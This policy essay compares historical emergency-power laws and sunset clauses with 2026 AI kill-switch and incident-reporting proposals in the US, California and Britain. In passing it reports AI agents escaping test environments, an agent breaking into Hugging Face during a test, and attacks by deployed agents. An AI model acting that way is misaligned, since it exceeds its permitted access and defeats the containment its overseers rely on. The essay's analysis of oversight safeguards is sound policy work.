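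The second is an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in April 2015. President Biden's 2023 order on AI amended it and called for cloud companies to check their foreign customers. The proposed AI monitoring therefore drew on emergency powers that another president had invoked eight years earlier for a different problem. The connection is reasonable, since hackers also rent cloud computers, but nobody declaring an emergency in 2015 was thinking about large training runs.

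### What the courts have limited

American courts have recently restricted how presidents use emergency powers, but they have mostly avoided deciding whether an emergency exists. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected President Biden's use of the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. In both cases the justices asked what the statute allowed.

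The tariff ruling did not end the emergency. Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency in April 2025 and continued it for another year on 24 March 2026, a month after the ruling, according to the Brennan Center's list.

Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that courts have little to check under nearly 100 provisions whose only condition is that the president has declared an emergency. His main example is Trump's energy emergency of January 2025. The administration cited an energy shortage to keep coal plants open while it also blocked wind farms. Diamond wants courts to examine the facts behind such claims more closely.

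Other reformers would make emergency declarations expire unless Congress approved them. The ARTICLE ONE Act would set the limit at 30 days, according to Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers*. Somin and Braver propose 10 to 14 days. Both plans would restore Congress's control without a legislative veto, since the powers would end if Congress did nothing.

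### How the Coronavirus Act ended

Britain's Coronavirus Act largely ended on time. It became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it, and contained what Molloy (2020) called a wave of temporary measures. Most of the act was set to expire after two years. Ministers had to report on it every two months, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers.

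MPs voted to keep the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. But ministers dropped many of them early, including the power to detain people who might be infectious, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. Ministers extended a few provisions for up to six months, and Parliament made some useful ones permanent, such as arrangements for following court hearings by video.

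This act differed from the terrorism laws in several ways. Its burdens fell on almost everyone, including the voters and party members on whom the government depended. The public could also see deaths fall and vaccines arrive, whereas the end of a terrorist threat is hard to see. Few officials had built careers around the act's powers, so fewer people had a lasting interest in keeping them.

The government could also give up the Coronavirus Act because it kept other powers. Ministers had ordered England's lockdowns not under that act but under a 1984 public health law, updated in 2008, which is still in force. Scottish ministers had no equivalent permanent power before the pandemic, and the Scottish Parliament gave them one in 2022. The act's expiry is therefore good evidence that Parliament can discard a temporary law, but weaker evidence that the state's emergency powers returned to their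 earlier level.

### Comparative studies of sunset clauses

Scholars have compared sunset clauses in several countries, mostly by studying a few laws closely. John Ip's 2013 article in *Public Law* covers counter-terrorism laws in countries including Britain, the United States and Canada. He found that renewal was often perfunctory but that a deadline could sometimes force real reconsideration.

Canada is the clearest case. In 2001 its parliament let judges compel witnesses to testify about terrorism and let police arrest people to prevent an attack. Both powers were due to expire after about five years, and in February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing them. The authorities had hardly used them, so ending them had little practical effect. Parliament restored both in 2013.

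McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found sunset clauses in only two of Australia's federal anti-terrorism laws. One, from 2003, let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, question and detain people not suspected of a crime. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that that law's sunset clause and the official review attached to it would change little, because politics would decide whether to renew the powers.

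That forecast was about half right. ASIO never used the detention power, which made it easy to abolish, and Parliament repealed it in 2020 after several renewals. But the same amendment extended compulsory questioning, which ASIO had used, to espionage and foreign interference, and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that American sunset clauses make matters worse because legislators who dislike a bill accept it as temporary, and later renewals entrench it. This is plausible, but testing it requires knowing whether the bill would have failed without the clause. After the Birmingham bombings, Parliament would almost certainly have passed its emergency law without one. Berman's argument applies better where opponents had enough votes to bargain.

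Two broader studies are more favourable. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) compares the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. It distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which try something on a limited scale and require an evaluation before legislators decide whether to continue. France's camera trial was an experimental law of this kind, yet parliament voted to extend it despite poor results. Kouroutakis's *Sunset clauses* (2014) examines their history and constitutional value, and defends them as a way for a legislature to keep some control over a government.

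None of these works follows a large random sample of temporary laws, so they can't show what share of them ends on time. They are more useful for understanding how renewals go wrong. For laws passed after a crisis has begun, the Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends a sunset of four to five years. That avoids a vote during the panic, but Britain's five-year renewal without debate suggests that waiting does not by itself lead to a careful review.

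### The ratchet effect and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known version of the general claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), arguing that the American government expands in each crisis and contracts afterwards, but not all the way. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. Higgs thought that spending understates the effect, because laws, agencies and public expectations survive even when budgets shrink. For example, employers still withhold income tax from wages, a practice that began in 1943 to help pay for the war.

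In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject this picture as a general account of civil liberties. If every crisis permanently reduced liberty, they argue, Americans should have very little left after two centuries of wars and scares, yet they have more free speech than in 1798 or 1918. Posner and Vermeule also ask why liberty would only shrink, since politicians who pass a law in fear can repeal it when they are calm. Some powers may also survive because they turned out to be useful.

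The historical objection to standby capabilities is strong, because few have stayed unused until they were abolished. One exception is the Emergency Detention Act of 1950, which let the US government intern suspected spies and saboteurs during a declared emergency. Officials prepared camps but never used the power, and Congress repealed the act in 1971.

American emergency declarations, though, do have the missing mechanism. The president can renew a declaration with a short notice, while ending it against the president's wishes takes two thirds of both houses of Congress. British ministers had a similar advantage, because a government with a majority could usually win a renewal vote. Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power grew after September 2001 and has only expanded since. Canaparo and Larkin (2023),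 in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, blame presidents of both parties. A ratchet therefore seems to depend on who has to act to keep a power, so Higgs's examples and his critics' can both be right.

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. A yearly risk of 4%, for example, would become 7%. The declarations may not have caused all of the difference, because the wars and unrest that lead to emergencies can also damage democracy directly.

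*Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, 2022) examines how constitutions design emergency powers. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Basic rights suffered more after natural disasters where it was easier to declare an emergency. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, even after allowing for the severity of the disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Badly governed countries may also write looser constitutions, which would produce the same pattern.

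### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve it for about two months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%, so that a minority of just over a fifth could end the emergency by blocking renewal.

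Ackerman's proposal would make emergency powers harder to renew as the first shock fades. A government that wanted to keep them for a year would have to persuade most of its opponents that it was using them fairly. Critics can object that a small minority might end the powers while the emergency was still real. Ackerman answers that few opposition politicians would risk being blamed for the next attack.

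As a rough test, the table applies his percentages to the French National Assembly's votes on the six extensions, although most of the extensions lasted longer than two months.

| Vote | For and against | Share in favour | Ackerman's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551–6 | 98.9% | 50% |
| February 2016 | 212–31 | 87.2% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46–20 | 69.7% | 70% |
| July 2016 | 489–26 | 95.0% | 80% |
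| December 2016 | 288–32 | 90.0% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137–13 | 91.3% | 80% |

Ackerman's rule, which requires a larger majority for each successive extension, would probably not have shortened the French emergency much. The third extension would have failed under it by one vote, but only 66 of 577 deputies voted for or against that extension, and the government would surely have brought more of its supporters to the chamber if it had needed them. The fourth extension passed easily, days after a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice.

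Ackerman's rule would have more effect on powers that divide the parties. The border-wall emergency had the support of only 41 senators, so it would have failed at the first step. The renewal of section 702, which 55% of the House voted for in April 2026, would have failed at the second. The rule is therefore a better defence against partisan emergencies than against popular ones, where the people harmed are often a minority with few votes in parliament.

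South Africa's 1996 constitution has a version of this rule. It limits a state of emergency to 21 days, lets a majority of the National Assembly extend it once, and requires 60% for each further extension. These limits did not apply during the COVID-19 pandemic because the government declared a state of disaster instead, under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted more than two years.

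### Laws written in calm and laws written in haste

The laws below show no clear relationship between how quickly a law passed and its later record. Supporters of early preparation say that a frightened legislature writes worse laws. If they are right, laws that passed quickly should have a worse record.

| Law | Time in parliament | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's War Measures Act 1914 | 5 days | In force until 1988 |
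| Britain's first temporary terrorism act, 1974 | About 2 days | Renewed and replaced until 2001 |
| Terrorism Act 2000 | Nearly 8 months | Permanent, but section 44 was abused and later replaced |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | 10 months, after a published draft | Permanent, not used in the pandemic |
| France's security law of 2017 | 4 months | Its emergency-style powers became permanent in 2021 |
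| Coronavirus Act 2020 | 6 days | Most of it expired in 2022 |

Parliament spent nearly eight months on the Terrorism Act 2000, at a time of relative peace and after an official inquiry, and still approved section 44. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, and most of it expired on schedule, but the haste did some damage. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the charges brought under the act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that every one was wrong, largely because police and prosecutors had confused the act with the separate lockdown rules.

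Officials may also have drafted a bill long before parliament rushed it through. The Coronavirus Act grew out of a draft bill for a flu pandemic, which officials had prepared after an exercise in 2016. The 1974 terrorism act borrowed from a 1939 law against an earlier IRA campaign, and officials had reportedly drafted much of it before the Birmingham bombings. Because these drafts existed, ministers could introduce each bill within days, which left legislators almost no time to improve it.

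Canada comes closest to a fair comparison because it has passed two laws for similar purposes, one in haste and one calmly. The War Measures Act, passed at the start of the First World War, let the cabinet declare an emergency without a vote or an end date. The government used it in October 1970, after separatists in Quebec kidnapped two officials. Police arrested 497 people and charged 62.

Canada's Parliament replaced the War Measures Act in 1988 with the Emergencies Act, which requires a parliamentary vote on every declaration and an inquiry afterwards, and ends a public-order emergency after 30 days unless Parliament extends it. The government first used the new act against the truckers' protests of February 2022. It revoked the declaration after nine days, during which banks froze about 280 accounts. Healy calls the powers staggering because banks could freeze a protester's account without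 a court order. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled the declaration unreasonable.

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 had better safeguards than the War Measures Act it replaced, and its use in 2022 was shorter than the older law's use in 1970, which supports drafting emergency laws in calm periods. But Canada had also adopted a constitutional charter of rights in 1982, and the road blockades of 2022 were a different problem from the kidnappings of 1970. The drafters of the 1988 law had also learned from 70 years of experience with the older one. A country writing its first AI emergency law would have no such experience, even if it drafted the law calmly.

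No study seems to separate the effect of calm drafting from these other causes, so emergency laws cannot supply figures for the earlier inequality, *a* < *q* × *b*. They do cast doubt on the assumption that the calm system will replace the hasty one. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act was meant to replace hasty lawmaking in emergencies. Regulations made under it lapse within 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven. In March 2020 ministers chose instead to use the older public health law and a new act, which gave them more time and Parliament less control.

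## How current AI emergency proposals compare with the safeguards that held

Legislators can still copy the safeguards that worked elsewhere, because none of the main AI emergency proposals of 2026 had become law by 5 December. The most advanced, an American bill, is still in committee. California has recommendations but no bill yet, and the British government has refused the power that members of the House of Lords asked for. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has published an outline for legislation.

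### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep a working way to slow or stop their most powerful AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

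This trigger is closer to Britain's section 47A than to section 44, because it requires more than an official's view that a shutdown would be "expedient". Its weak point is the word "risky". Models often do unintended things, and somebody has to judge which of those actions are dangerous enough to count as risky.

The bill applies only to large commercial systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests. Training must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the assumptions used earlier. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as many. A threshold fixed in dollars therefore allows more computing as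 prices fall, whereas one fixed in operations covers more and more organisations. This gives some protection against the bill covering more targets, at least until Congress changes the figures.

Congress may soon have good reasons to widen the bill's scope. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

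Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is too slow for an emergency. If Homeland Security learned of a rogue agent two weeks late, it might be too late to prevent most of the harm. Officials would probably ask for faster and more detailed reports, and a bill that initially required only an off switch could end up creating a monitoring system.

For now, the main duties the bill imposes are to maintain the switch and report incidents. Neither requires a national register of who computes what, the record other agencies would most want. The company also operates the switch, much as a phone company's employee must activate a wiretap under CALEA.

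Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, when his party takes control of both houses. However, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI legislation will still have to survive a presidential veto.

### California's recommendations

Newsom's recommendations of 18 November would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies them by the federal government's failure to act, and also cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

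California could use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This condition is useful because a company that acts promptly would never receive a shutdown order. But state officials would apparently decide which systems are dangerous, and much depends on how a bill defines "dangerous."

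Even without an emergency, California would collect much more information than the federal bill requires. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours, disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and undergo independent testing throughout training and use.

The recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud service. The sums may be small, but CalCompute would then depend partly on income from the audits, which could make the monitoring harder to end.

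Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

A federal law could override parts of the plan. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill in the House, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws. If the state and federal governments both collect incident reports, each will hold a copy, and the weaker set of rules will determine how safe the data are.

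### Plans to slow AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He calls this an early outline. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely.

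The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The plan has no legal force, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic.

The speed limit in Amodei's plan applies every day and has no emergency trigger, so the plan doesn't depend on a promise to leave a system unused. But enforcing the limit requires someone to know what a company's newest model is doing inside the company, which creates a different risk. An evaluator with an employee's access may learn a great deal about the company's code, staff and customers, and a prosecutor could later demand the evaluator's notes or testimony.

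The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is even further from legislation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These would presumably include a way to verify what other countries' developers are doing. The letter creates no powers, so the answers to most questions about safeguards will depend on any law or treaty that follows.

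### Britain's refusal

Fadilpašić reports that the British peers asked for a "vital safety net" in September 2026. The government refused within days. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off".

The UK government rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI because it thought blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He thought one country could not make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers and control of the whole infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*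 (2026). On 14 September, Monitor reported that Parliament still had to vote on the proposal.

The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers a general power to make emergency regulations against events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of energy supplies or communications. They could probably use it to close a British data centre. The act has the time limit and parliamentary check described earlier, and it requires no AI monitoring beforehand. It would be just as ineffective against a system running abroad.

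### Eight questions for each proposal

The table compares the three more detailed proposals with the closest precedent for each safeguard. "Open" marks a question to check in a proposal's full text before supporting or opposing it. It does not mean that the safeguard is missing.

| Question | Closest precedent | H.R. 9917 | California | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger, and who decides? | Section 47A: a senior officer reasonably suspects an attack | A risky action the developer did not intend; Secretary of Homeland Security | An emergency that the company refuses to contain; state officials | None for the speed limit, which always applies |
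| What monitoring runs in normal times? | Corona-Warn-App: no central list of contacts | Incident reports | Audits, incident reports, computing used to automate AI development | Evaluators inside companies, audits |
| Does a statute bar other uses of the data? | German toll law | Open | Not under the current law on incident reports | Open |
| Must an independent body approve each use? | Magistrates for council surveillance | Consultation with other federal officials; court approval open | September order silent | Open |
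| Does expiry stop collection? | American phone records in June 2015 | Open | September order silent | Open |
| Does anyone count and publish the uses? | FBI searches for Americans | Open | Current law requires a yearly summary of incidents, not of how officials use the reports | Open |
| Must officials delete the data? | German toll data, after 120 days at most | Open | September order silent | Open |
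| Does the design prevent other uses? | Corona-Warn-App | Partly: the company operates the switch | Partly: the company operates the switch | No: evaluators can see many kinds of information |

The silent entries for California refer to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), in which Newsom commissioned the recommendations. He asked for advice on at least four subjects: auditors inside AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety documents, a kill switch, and a broader definition of the incidents they must report. He did not ask who should approve a shutdown, when the power should expire, or what else officials may do with the data. The experts were free to go further, and a bill could still settle these points.

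Frazier complained in October that lawmakers had left the basic terms of a shutdown power unclear. H.R. 9917 is fairly specific about who gives the order and which companies it covers, so his criticism applies more to when a shutdown is justified.

Two gaps seem most important. The proposals set no firm rule on what else officials may do with incident reports, and they put much more effort into independent checks on companies than into checks on the officials who would use the powers.

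### Who else could use the incident reports

California already collects incident reports under Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Only staff with a specific need may see reports about a company's internal use of its models.

But the law also lets the state's emergency office or its Attorney General pass incident reports to the federal government or to "appropriate state agencies". They must first consider risks such as exposing trade secrets. The law doesn't list the purposes for which recipients may use the reports. If a report named the customer whose account a rogue agent had used, and tax inspectors asked for it, the office could decide that their agency was appropriate. A 48-hour deadline and a broader definition of incidents would give the state more reports to share under the same rule.

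The federal bill would send reports to the Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration agency has already obtained addresses from tax records. Immigration officers would have little interest in most AI incident reports, but they might be interested in one with details of foreign staff or customers.

Congress has already written a limit that the bill's sponsors could copy. A 2022 law on cyberattacks will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to an agency in the same department. Federal agencies may use those reports only for listed purposes, such as improving cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes connected with the attack. Governments may not take regulatory action against a company using information that comes solely from its report.

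This limit is looser than the German toll ban, since "serious economic harm" could cover a lot, but it is much tighter than "appropriate state agencies" and gives companies a reason to report candidly. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents. The lawsuit may well be justified, but a company that expects its own report to become evidence against it has a reason to write as little as possible. A complete ban on using reports in court would go too far and could shield negligent companies. The 2022 law avoids this partly by leaving investigators free to gather the same facts from other sources.

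### Who checks the officials

California's plan emphasizes auditors' independence from AI companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The experts therefore suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence, and perhaps assign their work.

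These measures would make auditors less dependent on the companies but more dependent on the state. An auditor that discovered officials were using its findings for an unrelated investigation would have to criticise the body that controlled its licence. In his September order, Newsom asked about independent checks on whether the kill switch works, but such checks would not show whether officials had a good reason to use it.

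H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other senior officials, but all three serve the same president. The same would have been true of the two holders of the Clipper chip's keys. British Home Secretaries were supposed to check the police's section 44 designations but apparently never refused one.

Companies could presumably challenge a shutdown order in court, but the penalties would push them to obey first. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, which would reach $500 million in 25 days, the minimum yearly revenue in the bill's second test. That pressure is useful if the order is justified, but if it isn't, a company might lose weeks of business before a judge ruled, and its customers would lose the service.

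American surveillance law deals with the usual objection to prior approval, that an emergency leaves no time for it, by letting approval come afterwards. The Attorney General may begin emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to the FISA court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop. Under a similar AI law, a shutdown order could take effect at once and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge found that the trigger had been met. The deadline would be shorter because a shutdown affects many more people.

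A judge would need grounds to refuse, which judges often lacked when they approved secret searches under the PATRIOT Act. H.R. 9917's loss-of-control trigger at least gives a judge the factual question of whether the model did something dangerous that its developer had not intended. A judge would have much less to examine under a law that let officials stop any system they considered dangerous.

### Reporting duties built on emergency statutes

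The first US requirement to report large AI training runs came from laws that Congress had written for other purposes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, to make developers tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the security of the finished models and the results of safety tests. The order's provisions on foreign cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the national emergency over hacking declared in 2015.

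These statutes limited the duties in ways that had little to do with AI. The emergency powers act covers only transactions in which a foreigner has some interest, so it could not support a register of purely domestic customers. The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, but that provision does not authorise anyone to switch off a model. Reports are confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Neither the act nor Biden's order set a date for deleting the reports.

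A proposed rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers was still unfinished when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The revocation is weak evidence that powers of this kind are easy to end, because it left the underlying statutes in place, along with a January 2021 order in which Trump had used the hacking emergency to call for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. It also did not require the Commerce Department to delete the reports it had already received.

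A later president could therefore try to restore the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, and could leave out any limits in the earlier order. A court might object, since the justices read the emergency powers act closely in *Learning Resources*. A developer could ask them whether a law about defence production covers routine reports on commercial AI.

A dedicated statute such as H.R. 9917 would be harder to put in place and to end. Congress could specify permitted uses, require judicial approval and set a deletion date, and no president could remove these safeguards alone. But if a president wanted to keep the power after Congress had lost confidence in it, repeal would take a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, unless the statute had an expiry date that ended collection as well as new orders.
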